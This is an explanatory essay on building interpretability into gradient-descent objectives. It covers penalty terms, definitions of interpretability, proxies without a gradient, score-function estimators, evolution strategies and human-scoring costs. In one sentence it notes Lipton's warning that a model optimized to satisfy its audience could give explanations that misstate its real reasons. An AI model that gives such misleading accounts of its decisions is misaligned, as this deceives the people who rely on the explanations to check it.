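# Turning vague human properties such as interpretability into objectives for gradient descent

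## How gradient descent trains a model, and what people mean by interpretability

Gradient descent trains most modern machine-learning models by repeatedly making small changes to the numbers inside them to improve a computed score. Many users want the finished model to be interpretable, which roughly means that a person can understand how it gets from an input to an output. Doctors may want to check the reasoning behind a predicted risk of sepsis before they act on it, and a lender may have to tell an applicant why it refused a loan. Training for accuracy alone does not reliably produce an interpretable model. Interpretability is hard to add to the score because gradient descent needs quantities that a computer can calculate, and interpretability depends on what people can do with a model.

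### One step of training

Suppose a model predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital from a severity score $x$. A simple choice is a straight line, $\hat{y} = wx + b$, where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction and $w$ and $b$ are the parameters, the numbers that training can change. Researchers write $\theta$ for all of a model's parameters together. Suppose also that there are two training instances, a patient with severity 1 who stayed 3 days and a patient with severity 2 who stayed 5. If training starts at $w = 1$ and $b = 0$, the model first predicts 1 day and 2 days.

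The loss measures how bad those predictions are. A common choice for a line is the average squared error, here $(2^2 + 3^2)/2 = 6.5$. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter rises. For $w$, this rate is the average of $2(\hat{y} - y)x$ over the two patients, which is −8. For $b$, it is the average of $2(\hat{y} - y)$, which is −5. So raising $w$ by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.08.

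Gradient descent updates each parameter by subtracting its gradient times a small number called the learning rate, as described in Calvin University's *Linear Regression the Really Hard Way (gradient descent)*. With a learning rate of 0.1, $w$ becomes $1 + 0.8 = 1.8$ and $b$ becomes 0.5. The predictions are now 2.3 and 4.1 days, and the loss has dropped from 6.5 to 0.65.

Training repeats this iteration until the loss stops falling, which takes about 1,000 iterations in the worked example in Google's *Linear regression*. For a straight line, one could instead solve for the best $w$ and $b$ directly. Most deep learning objectives have no such solution, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning*, so training has to use small numerical steps.

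With more data, each iteration usually uses only a small group of instances, called a batch. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, trained a small neural network to tell points above a parabola from points below it. They drew 500 points, kept 30% for testing, and went through the other 350 in batches of 100, 250 times. That makes between 750 and 1,000 updates, depending on how the 50 points left over from each pass are handled. Even this toy network has more than 11,000 parameters.

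### Adding a second property to the objective

The general form of the objective leaves room for something besides accuracy:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \left( \sum_{n=1}^{N} L(y_n, \hat{y}_n) + \lambda \Psi(\theta) \right)$$

The sum runs over the $N$ training instances. For instance $n$, $y_n$ is the correct answer, $\hat{y}_n$ is the model's prediction and $L$ is the loss. The penalty term $\Psi(\theta)$ is a number computed from the parameters, and it should be larger for less desirable models. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy. When $\lambda$ is zero, the penalty has no effect, and when it is very large, accuracy hardly matters. "Arg min" means the parameters that make the whole bracket as small as possible, which are called $\theta^*$.

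Engineers mostly use penalty terms to help a model do well on new data. Matthew Barnett's LessWrong post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* (2019) describes them more broadly, as a way to express a preference for some models over others. For example, a penalty on the squares of the weights favors models with weights near zero. The formula also allows a penalty that favors models people can read.

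Such a preference can be cheap when many models fit the data equally well. Suppose a clerical accident put the severity score into the hospital's table twice, in two columns that always agree. The model now has two weights, and with $b = 1$ any pair that adds up to 2 fits both patients perfectly. Weights of 2 and 0 will do, and so will 502 and −500. The loss is zero in both cases, but a reader would much rather have the first. If $\Psi$ counts the non-zero weights, the first model costs $\lambda$ and the second costs $2\lambda$, and the penalty settles the matter with no loss of accuracy. (A count gives gradient descent no slope to follow, which is a difficulty of its own.)

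In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021) start from the well-known observation that deep networks often have many solutions of similar accuracy. They infer that training might find one of the more readable solutions if the objective rewarded readability. They argue that an ordinary loss does not, so training settles on whatever complicated rule does well on the task. Anyone who wants an explanation must then approximate that rule with a small decision tree or a short list of features. Wu and colleagues call this problem "somewhat ill-posed", since there may be no small tree that the network resembles. The resulting explanations tend to hold only near one input, or to describe the whole network only roughly.

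The AI researcher Josh Batson made a similar contrast in an interview with Lawfare. Engineers write every line of an ordinary program, so people can step through it, whereas training produces something closer to "grown" than designed. The other way to get a readable model is to design it by hand, but Daniel Filan, in *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, suspects that this is hard to do for models that are also capable. Ideally, he would penalize opacity during training, with little or no drop in performance.

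Training a model with a penalty for complexity may reduce its accuracy, whereas explaining it afterwards does not. Whether the loss is small depends on the problem. Wu and colleagues assume that a simple and accurate solution exists, but acknowledge that in many domains it may not, in which case strong pressure towards simplicity greatly increases error. In such cases, they ask for a separate simple rule in each of several regions, much as intensive-care physicians expect different treatment rules for different kinds of patient.

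The parabola experiment also shows that the kind of simplicity matters. The usual penalties on the size of the weights did not give both a small tree and good predictions at any value of $\lambda$, while a penalty designed to shrink the tree did. This is a toy problem, scored on the measure that the new penalty was built to improve, so it is better evidence that the choice of penalty matters than that a model can be made readable without losing accuracy.

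### Several properties under one name

It is unclear what $\Psi$ should measure, because the field has never agreed on what "interpretable" means. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers called their models interpretable without saying in what sense. That complaint still applies ten years later. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares a range of supposedly readable models, calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept", and *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) observes that most work on the subject still defines it informally.

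Lipton distinguishes several ideas that people call interpretability. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is subjective, though Lipton thinks human limits keep the ambiguity within a few orders of magnitude. He also notes that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the number of steps in a single prediction, because a huge model can need only a few steps for any one prediction.

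Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have a plain meaning by itself. A question in a decision tree, such as "is diastolic blood pressure over 150?", has such a meaning. The weights of a linear model seem to as well, but they can change depending on which other inputs are included. For example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight depending on whether the data also include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

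Both of these are about how the model works. Post-hoc (after-the-fact) explanations instead give useful information about the output, such as a sentence of justification, a map of the pixels that mattered most, or a few similar past cases. Lipton remarks that if human beings are interpretable at all, it is in this sense, since the way people decide and the way they explain their decisions may be quite separate. Because of that separation, an explanation can misstate the real reasons for a decision. Admissions officers have credited decisions to "leadership" or "originality" where the real pattern was discrimination, and an algorithm optimized to satisfy its audience could produce similarly misleading explanations.

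Lipton argues that a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, and so rejects the common belief that decision trees and linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. A full tree whose paths are all three questions long has 7 questions, which fit on an index card, but one whose paths are all twenty questions long has 1,048,575. A person could still work out any single answer from the larger tree in a few minutes, but nobody could take in the whole tree.

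Barnett adds a harder case, Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use. The program plays out many possible continuations from the current position, partly at random, counts which first moves tend to win, and uses those counts to pick its move. The method is short and well understood. But if "interpretable" means that a person can reproduce the decisions in reasonable time, then a strong program of this kind cannot be interpretable, because otherwise people could beat it by imitating it.

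To deal with this, he distinguishes two abilities. Decision simulatability is the ability to step through the procedure and reach the same output. Theory simulatability is the ability to study the algorithm for a few hours and then run it with a pen and a blank sheet of paper, without the source. A person could do this with the search program, though very slowly. A large neural network fails this second test because no one can memorize the weights, and hours of studying them would not reveal the method.

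| Test | Tree of 7 questions | Tree of about a million questions | Game-playing search program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out one output in minutes, model at hand | Yes, 3 questions | Yes, 20 questions | No, far too many imagined games |
| Take in the whole model at once | Yes | No | Yes, as a method |
| Give each part a plain meaning | Yes, if the inputs have one | Yes, if the inputs have one | Yes |
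| Operate it from memory after a few hours' study | Yes | No | Yes, very slowly |

One reader of the post objected that a large decision tree fails the memory test for the same reason a network does, and Barnett agreed that large trees are much less interpretable than small ones. Another argued that networks pass the test too, because anyone who knows the training data and procedure could rebuild one from scratch. Barnett replied that this makes the training procedure transparent, which is not the same as understanding the resulting model.

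The best objection was to Barnett's claim that a person can simulate a model only if the model is at or below human level. Training might in principle discover a radically simple rule that no one had thought of, which people could then follow easily. This objection seems right, and it matters here because such rules are much of what we would hope to get from a readability penalty. Barnett did not want the definition taken too seriously, and suggested "practically simulatable" as a better phrase.

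### Defining the property by a task

The table has no column total, and it would be hard to give it one without knowing what the model is for. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) take a similar position in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, which is as loose as the other definitions, and they say that most evaluation in the field amounts to "you'll know it when you see it". But they propose making the term precise by naming a task and measuring how well people do it.

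Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three levels of evaluation. The most direct tests the model with real users doing their actual job, such as doctors making diagnoses with its help. A cheaper one gives ordinary people a simplified task. They might see an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output, or see the output as well and have to say what would need to change for the model to give a different one. The cheapest involves no people and scores the model on a formal proxy, such as how few features it uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this last level is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy can be trusted. It is also the only level that resembles a $\Psi(\theta)$.

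On this view, the three example models are no longer puzzling, because how interpretable each one is depends on the task. If the task is to predict the next output, the million-question tree works well and the search program works badly. If the task is to find out whether a lending model uses an applicant's ethnic origin, a reader can tell at a glance from the small tree but might have to look through a million questions in the large one. An engineer looking for a fault in the method would probably prefer the search program to the large tree.

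How interpretable a model is depends on the user as much as on the task. A clinician at the bedside has seconds or minutes to make a decision, while a scientist may have days. Doshi-Velez and Kim also expect that domain experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know over a smaller, more opaque one. These are hypotheses, but if they hold, no single number can measure a model's interpretability for every user.

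*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) leaves people out of the definition of interpretability. Once certain premises are fixed, it treats interpretability as a formal property that mathematics or measurement can establish without a user study. This is attractive to anyone who wants a penalty term, but human judgment still seems to enter through the premises, since someone has to decide which formal property is worth having. Under the paper's approach, any claim that a human can correctly predict what a model will do still needs a user study.

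Even the narrower term, simulatability, has begun to change meaning. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses it for the degree to which an explanation helps someone predict a model's outputs, which a person could do from a good hint without carrying out any of the model's steps. Wu and colleagues keep Lipton's older sense and measure it by average path length, the average number of questions needed to reach an answer in a decision tree that imitates the network. Because this measures single decisions, a tree with a million questions can still score well if most decisions use only a few of them. Barnett doubts that single decisions matter most for safety, where people need to know whether a system follows some bad policy in general. He described that kind of understanding but had no formula for it.

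## What an objective must supply at every training step

Strictly, gradient descent needs $\Psi$ to be a differentiable function that a computer can evaluate on every training instance at every iteration. Squared error easily meets this standard, but interpretability does not because it depends on the user and the task. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018) gives this dependence as the reason interpretability is hard to build into training. Each part of the standard has a good reason but is somewhat too strong, and the requirement to evaluate $\Psi$ at every iteration is the hardest to get around.

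### Scores that go out of date

Training uses a huge number of loss values but needs very little human input to compute them. In the hospital example, someone had to look up the two patients' lengths of stay only once. These labels are facts about the patients, so they stay correct whatever $w$ and $b$ are. After the first step changed the predictions, the program could immediately compute the new loss using the same labels.

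An interpretability rating describes a model with particular parameter values, and training changes those values. Suppose doctors study the line with $w = 1$ and $b = 0$ and rate its difficulty as 3 out of 10. One iteration later, $w$ is 1.8 and $b$ is 0.5, and nobody has rated that model. The doctors could safely assume the same rating applies, since all straight lines are about equally easy to follow. They could not assume this for a neural network, because training can turn a simple rule into a convoluted one without adding parameters.

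The parabola experiment used the same 350 labels throughout training. But training produced between 750 and 1,000 different networks, and people would have to rate each one separately. If they instead rated an explanation of each prediction, they would have to rate 87,500 explanations, because training makes 250 passes through the 350 points and the network has changed each time a point comes up again.

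Even if an old rating were still accurate, it could not guide training. A stored rating of 3 is a constant that adds the same amount to the objective for every $\theta$, so its gradient is zero and it doesn't affect training. A fresh rating of the current model has the same defect, because a single number doesn't indicate which way to change $\theta$. The objective has to supply, in some form, scores for models slightly different from the current one.

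There is some evidence from image recognition on how fast a score goes out of date. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, trained a common image classifier, ResNet-50, for 100 passes over the ImageNet picture collection. After each pass, they measured how understandable its units (single neurons or channels) were. Given some pictures that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, the task is to tell which of two new pictures activates it more. People took this test in earlier studies, but here a program does it by comparing pictures for similarity. The score is the program's average probability of choosing correctly, and guessing would give 0.5.

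The untrained network already scored above 0.5. The average then jumped to about 0.93 during the first pass and declined over the rest of training, while accuracy rose. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colors and basic shapes, which people recognize easily, and later replaces them with more complicated ones. Reusing the score from the end of the first pass would have overrated the network for the rest of training.

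This result comes from one network, and the score is a program's estimate, although it correlates at 0.80 with people's answers about individual units. The score was also measured only once per pass, so the experiment cannot show how much it changed between iterations. But a decline that takes 99 passes is probably very small per iteration, which suggests that "at every iteration" is too strong. A score that is a few steps old may be good enough if the steps are small. Wu and colleagues rely on this in their medical and speech experiments, where they update their estimate of the path length every 25 steps using measurements of recent networks. They warn that with a large learning rate even recent measurements soon stop being useful.

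Some human judgments, such as a reader's rating of a particular sentence as clear, stay true however the model's parameters change. But the updated model writes different sentences. A reward model can predict ratings for those, but one fitted once to a fixed set of outputs becomes unreliable as the outputs of the model in training become less like that set. Both *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) set out to fix this problem.

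### A sample of instances, or none

Training does not need the score of every instance at every iteration either. In the hospital example, the gradient for $w$ at the start was −8, the average of −4 from the patient with severity 1 and −12 from the patient with severity 2. A program that picked one of the two patients at random would get −4 or −12, but it would be right on average.

Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, a survey of these methods, explain that unbiased gradients make it possible to guarantee that training converges. They also want the estimates to vary little from sample to sample, because steadier gradients permit larger steps and so faster training. Larger batches reduce this variation. The typical error falls with the square root of the batch size, so a batch of 100 has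 a tenth of the error of a single instance.

The same reasoning covers any interpretability measure that is an average over instances, such as the average length of an explanation, but it covers other measures less well. In *Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization* (2026), the user specifies pairs of inputs in which one should matter more than the other, and by how much. For each pair, the program averages the difference in importance over the batch and applies a penalty if the average falls outside a permitted interval.

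Because the penalty is computed from a batch average, it can be wrong for any given batch. Suppose the penalty is zero when the average difference is between 0.2 and 0.8, and the true average difference is 0.3. Two batches with averages of 0.1 and 0.5 would give penalties of 0.1 and 0, or 0.05 on average, instead of zero. Small batches therefore make the model look worse than it is, though the error shrinks as batch size increases.

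Other measures describe the whole model and cannot be broken down by instance. One is the number of non-zero weights, which a program can count without any data. Another is the size of a decision tree that imitates the network, but measuring it requires data, and a single batch may be far too little.

Average path length depends on a tree that the program has to fit to many instances together. Each instance has its own path, but all the paths run through that one tree. In Wu and colleagues' sepsis experiment, every endpoint of the tree had to cover at least 1,000 examples. They trained in batches of 256 patients, who had 15 hourly records each on average. If each record counts as an example, a batch contains about 3,840. A tree fitted to one batch could then have at most three endpoints, and its average path would be shorter than two questions, however complicated the network was. The 7,070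 training patients together supply about 106,000 records, enough for a tree with around 100 endpoints.

Some penalties need one score per model instead of one per instance. They require fewer scores at each step, but each score still goes out of date when $\theta$ changes.

### Counts that have no slope

A count of weights gives gradient descent no slope to follow. For example, if a model has two weights, 0.5 and 0.05, and a reader can ignore any weight of size 0.1 or less, the reader has to deal with one weight. Raising or lowering either weight by 0.01 doesn't change this count, so the gradient is zero for both. The count changes only when a weight crosses 0.1, where it jumps and its gradient is undefined.

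A common substitute is the L1 penalty, the sum of the sizes of the weights. Here it is 0.55, and its slope is 1 for each weight. Another is a smooth version of the count:

$$\sum_i \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{|w_i| - 0.1}{0.05}\right), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function rises gradually from 0 to 1 and passes 0.5 at $z = 0$, so a weight well below the threshold adds little to the sum and a weight well above it adds almost exactly 1. The weight of 0.05 adds 0.27 here. The last column below gives both weights after one step on the penalty alone, with a learning rate of 0.01 and $\lambda = 1$.

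| Penalty | Value | Slope at 0.5 | Slope at 0.05 | Weights after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count above 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.05 |
| L1 sum | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 and 0.04 |
| Smooth count | 1.27 | 0.007 | 3.93 | 0.4999 and 0.011 |

The L1 penalty shrinks both weights by the same amount, even though the model may need the large one and could probably do without the small one. The smooth count nearly removes the small weight and barely changes the large one. But if the large weight of 0.5 were useless, a slope of 0.007 would take a very long time to remove it.

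The width of 0.05 in the formula is a compromise, because a narrower width makes the smooth count more accurate but gives gradient descent less slope to follow at the small weight. With a width of 0.01, the smooth count is 1.007, much closer to the true count, but the slope drops to 0.66. With a width of 0.005, the count is correct to four decimal places and the slope is 0.009.

*Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, 2017) smooths the count of nonzero weights by giving each weight a random gate. A weight counts as zero when its gate is shut, and training adjusts the probability that each gate is open. If two gates have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the number open in any one draw is 0, 1 or 2, but the expected number is 1.1, and it rises steadily as either probability increases.

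The accuracy term needs a slope as well, and a gate that is either fully open or fully shut would not provide one. Louizos therefore draws each gate's value from a continuous range that extends slightly past 0 and 1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. A gate can then be exactly shut and still vary smoothly between 0 and 1. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026) applies this method to networks that model how materials respond to load, partly to make the networks more readable, since a network with many active parameters can be hard to interpret even when it predicts well.

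The average path length of a tree that imitates a network is flat in $\theta$, like a count. The program fits the tree to the network's yes-or-no predictions, and a tiny change in $\theta$ usually flips none of them, so the tree and its average path length don't change. A simple sigmoid can't fix this, so Wu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the path length.

Gradient descent needs a slope that leads towards better models, so "differentiable" is a slightly misleading name for the requirement. The exact count is differentiable everywhere except at the threshold, but its derivative is zero and therefore useless for training. Engineers routinely use the L1 penalty even though it is not differentiable at zero.

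### Training from scores alone

Zimmermann and colleagues open their paper by saying that "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize", and end it by noting that a differentiable approximation of their score would be valuable for training models to be interpretable. The opening remark is closer to the truth than the strict requirement that a score be differentiable, because a program can estimate a slope from scores alone if it can get enough of them.

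The most direct method is finite differences, which means changing one parameter slightly and measuring what happens to the score:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_j} \approx \frac{F(\theta + \nu e_j) - F(\theta)}{\nu}$$

Here $F$ is the score, $\nu$ is a small number and $e_j$ means that only parameter $j$ changes. In the hospital example, the loss was 6.5 at $w = 1$ and $b = 0$. Raising $w$ to 1.01 lowers the loss to 6.42025, which gives an estimated slope of −7.975. Raising $b$ to 0.01 instead lowers it to 6.4501, which gives −4.99. The exact slopes are −8 and −5.

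That took three evaluations for two parameters. *Derivative-Free Optimization via Adaptive Sampling Strategies* (2024) points out that finite differences need $d + 1$ evaluations for $d$ parameters. The small parabola network would need more than 11,000 at every step and over eight million in a run. Finite differences also don't help with a count unless the change is big enough to cross the threshold. Raising the weight of 0.05 by 0.01 gives a slope of 0, but raising it by 0.06 gives about 17.

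A cheaper method exists for models that choose their outputs at random, as language models usually do. Let $p_\theta(z)$ be the probability that the model produces output $z$, and let $f(z)$ be the score of that output, for instance a reader's rating of a written explanation. The quantity to increase is the expected score, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_z p_\theta(z) f(z) = \sum_z f(z) \nabla_\theta p_\theta(z) = \sum_z p_\theta(z) f(z) \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)$$

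The left equality holds because $f(z)$ does not depend on $\theta$, and the right one holds because $\nabla_\theta \log p = (\nabla_\theta p)/p$. The final expression is an average over the model's outputs, so a program can estimate it by drawing a few outputs, multiplying each one's score by the gradient of its log-probability, and taking the mean. This method is called the score-function estimator, or REINFORCE.

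Training differentiates only the probabilities, which the model computes by formula. It uses the scores as plain numbers, so they can come from a person or from what Mohamed and colleagues call a black-box function, where only the output can be observed.

Suppose a model writes explanation A with probability $p = \text{sigmoid}(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is a single parameter, and explanation B otherwise. A reader scores A as 1 and B as 0, so the expected score is $p$. At $\theta = 0$ the two explanations are equally likely, and the true slope of the expected score is $p(1 - p) = 0.25$. We can estimate this slope from samples by multiplying each sample's score by the gradient of its log-probability, which is $1 - p = 0.5$ for A and $-p = -0.5$ for B. A sample of A gives $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and a sample of B gives $0 \times (-0.5) = 0$. The average is 0.25, which equals the true slope.

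But each sample misses by 0.25, as much as the slope itself, and it takes an average of about 100 samples to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the slope. The error can be much larger. If the reader scored the explanations 101 and 100, the true slope would be unchanged, but the samples would give 50.5 and −50. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) states that, in general, the estimator needs few assumptions and is unbiased under suitable conditions, but its variance can be high.

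One remedy is to subtract a typical score from each score before multiplying by the gradient of the log-probability. This does not change the average, because that gradient averages to zero over the model's own outputs. Subtracting 0.5 from scores of 1 and 0 makes both samples give exactly 0.25, though samples rarely agree exactly in real problems.

Interpretability researchers have used the score-function estimator for a decade. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), one part of a network picks out a few words from a text and another part makes its prediction from those words alone, so that the words serve as a justification. Picking a word is a yes-or-no choice with no gradient, so the method samples possible selections during training and scores them. The objective rewards accurate predictions and short selections of consecutive words. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*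 (2020) reports that this worked well but may suffer from high variance, because there are so many possible selections (more than a million for a 20-word sentence).

The derivation assumed that $f$ does not depend on $\theta$. That is true when $f$ scores the clarity of a given sentence, but not when it scores the model itself, for example by counting weights or measuring the size of a tree that imitates the model. These scores also involve no sampled output.

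Evolution strategies get around this by sampling the parameters. At each step the program makes several copies of the model, adds random noise $\sigma\epsilon$ to each copy's parameters, and scores each copy. It then moves the model's parameters towards the noise from high-scoring copies and away from the noise from low-scoring ones. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes this procedure for language models. Mathematically, the method is the score-function estimator again, with the noisy parameters in place of the output.

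The noise also gives flat measures a usable slope. If normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 is added to the weight of 0.05, the result is larger than 0.1 in size about 16% of the time. That probability rises smoothly with the weight, at a slope of about 4.8, not far from the sigmoid's 3.93. This method needs no hand-designed smooth formula, and it would also work on a tree's path length. Wu and colleagues knew they could use an optimizer that needs no derivatives, but they chose gradient descent because it trains networks quickly and robustly.

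Researchers disagree about how many copies are needed. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (2019) cites earlier work in which random directions gave efficient gradient estimates when there were about as many directions as parameters. A large network has far too many parameters for that. Yet Qiu, Gan and colleagues adjusted all the parameters of language models with billions of parameters in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025).

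According to *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), earlier researchers fine-tuned language models with as few as two evaluations per update and reported results comparable to ordinary fine-tuning, while training a language model from scratch took large populations. Fine-tuning may have needed fewer evaluations because it started from models that already worked. If so, rough estimates might be enough to adjust a finished model towards readability, but they seem much less promising for making a model readable from the start.

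*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) applies evolution strategies to another vague property, whether a language model can tell what it knows. The model answers a factual question and, in a separate run, says whether it knows the answer. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients in a network, cannot work across two separate runs. Evolution strategies need only the points each copy of the model earns, which are 2 for a correct answer it claimed to know, 0 for a wrong answer it claimed to know, and 1 in the other two cases.

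A model that gets 90% of questions right can be correct about its own knowledge 90% of the time by always claiming to know. Park and colleagues therefore used a stricter measure for evaluation, which compares how often the model claims knowledge when it is right with how often it does so when it is wrong. Unlike the points used in training, this measure can't be calculated for a single question. A score of 0 means the claims carry no information, and the researchers regard 1.0 as moderate. All five models they trained improved, from between 0.04 and 0.64 to between 0.89 and 1.02. Factual accuracy rose in four of them and fell by one percentage point in the smallest.

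So a score with no usable gradient can still train a model with billions of parameters, but it takes more evaluations, and each one must score a new network. With 30 copies per step, a run as short as the parabola experiment would require scoring 22,500 to 30,000 different networks. A panel of doctors could not score that many, though a program that counts weights or fits trees could.

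## Why people cannot supply the score or the specification themselves

Users could score the model while it trains, or they could write down beforehand what they want and have a program check it at every step. Scoring takes a lot of human effort because training produces so many different networks. Users need to write a specification only once, but it can include only what they can express in a form a program can evaluate.

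### Paying people to score a model during training

Wu and colleagues trained a small speech model to pick out "stop" sounds, such as "b" and "d", in recorded English sentences. These sounds interrupt the flow of air. Training went through 3,697 sentences 300 times in batches of 256, which took about 4,500 steps and 3,697 × 300 = 1,109,100 evaluations of a sentence.

Suppose a person gives an interpretability score at each of these evaluations, taking 10 seconds each time. The scoring would take about 3,080 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues provide a recent guide to the price in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026). They paid online participants $2.95 each to look at pictures that strongly activate some feature of an image model, then either click where the feature would appear in a new picture or describe it in words. They kept about 13,400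 answers from 377 people, so each answer cost about 8 cents. At that price, scoring the speech model would cost roughly $90,000.

Both assumptions are probably too low. Sessions in that study lasted 10 to 13 minutes, or 17 to 22 seconds per answer including instructions and practice, which would raise the total to between 5,200 and 6,800 hours. The researchers also paid about 60 people whose answers they discarded, so each usable answer cost nearly 10 cents. Sentences in the speech data average 614 moments, each with its own prediction, so 10 seconds would allow only a glance at an explanation of a whole sentence.

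The $90,000 pays for one run at one value of $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty. Changing $\lambda$ produces different networks, so the old answers cannot be reused. Comparing ten values would therefore cost about $900,000.

Training also has to pause at each step until the batch is scored, because the next batch must go through the updated network. One person would take 43 minutes to score a batch. A panel of 256 people could do it in 10 seconds, adding only 12.5 hours to the whole run. But ordinary training took about 141 seconds per step on the single processor that Wu and colleagues used, so the panel would spend most of its time waiting for the computer. Keeping all 256 people available throughout the run would cost around $770,000 at the study's rate of about $16 an hour. A much faster computer would shorten their wait, but scoring would then be the slower part of each step.

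These sums assume one answer per sentence per pass, which is not enough to give a slope. With evolution strategies, people would have to score every altered copy of the model, though they could save money by scoring only a sample of the sentences. The table shows how much these choices affect the time and cost over 4,500 steps, still assuming 10 seconds and 8 cents per answer.

| What people score | Answers | Hours | Cost |
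|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, every sentence in the batch | 1.1 million | 3,080 | $90,000 |
| 30 copies per step, every sentence in the batch | 33 million | 92,000 | $2.7 million |
| 30 copies per step, 10 sentences each | 1.35 million | 3,750 | $108,000 |
| 2 copies per step, 1 sentence each | 9,000 | 25 | $720 |

Almost anyone could carry out the procedure in the last row, but it seems unlikely to work. A program can detect a tiny difference in score between two nearly identical networks, but a person would probably give both the same rating, so the estimated slope would be zero, as it is for a count of weights. When the ratings did differ, the cause would often be the person's mood or attention. Making the networks more different would help people tell them apart, but it would make the slope less accurate for the current model.

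The cost grows in proportion to the number of answers. Language models train on far more text than 3,697 sentences, and a run that needed a billion answers would cost about $80 million and take 2.8 million hours. A rich company might be able to afford to score a small model this way, but the method becomes impractical for models well below the scale of those people most want to understand.

### Marking what the model should ignore

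People can avoid most of this effort by making statements about the data instead of the model. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) asks experts for a mask, a list of the input values that should not affect the prediction for a given example. One of its motivating cases is a hospital model that learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthma patients in the data had received better care. Training on more data from the same hospital would have repeated the error, while a doctor could have spotted it immediately.

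The method turns the mask into a penalty by using the input gradient. Unlike the gradients used so far, an input gradient measures how the model's output changes when an input value changes and the parameters stay fixed. If the output barely responds to small changes in a value, the model is ignoring that value, at least near that example. The full loss is

$$\sum_{n,k} -y_{nk} \log \hat{y}_{nk} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} \left( A_{nd} \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \right)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

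The first term is the usual classification loss, where $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability that example $n$ belongs to class $k$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights. In the middle term, $x_{nd}$ is input value $d$ of example $n$, and the mask entry $A_{nd}$ is 1 if that value should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Values with a mask entry of 0 add nothing to the middle term, however strongly the model relies on them.

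For example, suppose a simple model predicts whether a patient will stay longer than a week from a severity score and a bed number, and a doctor marks the bed number as irrelevant. If the model gives a patient a probability $p$ of a long stay, and the bed number has weight $w$ in the log-odds, the derivative in the brackets is $w(1 - 2p)$. With $w = 0.01$ and $p = 0.9$, this is −0.008. Squaring it and multiplying by $\lambda_1$, which is 1,000 in most of the experiments, gives a penalty of 0.064. For comparison, the first term is 0.105 if the patient stays longer than a week. Doubling $w$ while $p$ stays the same would quadruple the penalty to 0.256, so gradient descent can lower the penalty by shrinking $w$.

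Like a label, a mask does not go out of date, and the program only has to compute the new input gradient at each step, so speed is important. LIME, a popular method that explains a prediction by altering the input many times and fitting a simple model to the results, took 1.54 seconds per image in one of the experiments. At that rate, a batch of 256 would take more than six minutes. Input gradients took 0.000045 seconds per image, or about a hundredth of a second for the batch.

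The researchers chose to shrink the gradients of values that experts marked as irrelevant, rather than enlarge those of relevant values, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. They used a penalty instead of deleting the marked values because experts make mistakes, and a penalty lets the model keep using a wrongly marked value if it is useful enough.

Their main test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. On the ordinary images, their network classified 96% of test examples correctly. They then put a gray square, four pixels wide, in a randomly chosen corner of every image. In the training images, the square's shade depended on the digit, so a 3 always had a shade of 180 and a 7 a shade of 80. In the test images, the shades were random. Accuracy on the training images rose to 99.6%, but test accuracy fell to 55%, because the network had learned to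 rely on the squares. When the researchers masked the squares, test accuracy returned to its original level.

A second test combined flower measurements with breast tumor measurements, so that either set was enough to predict the label. The network averaged 92% accuracy on test data, but only 81% without the four flower measurements. After training with those measurements masked, the network was almost equally accurate with and without them.

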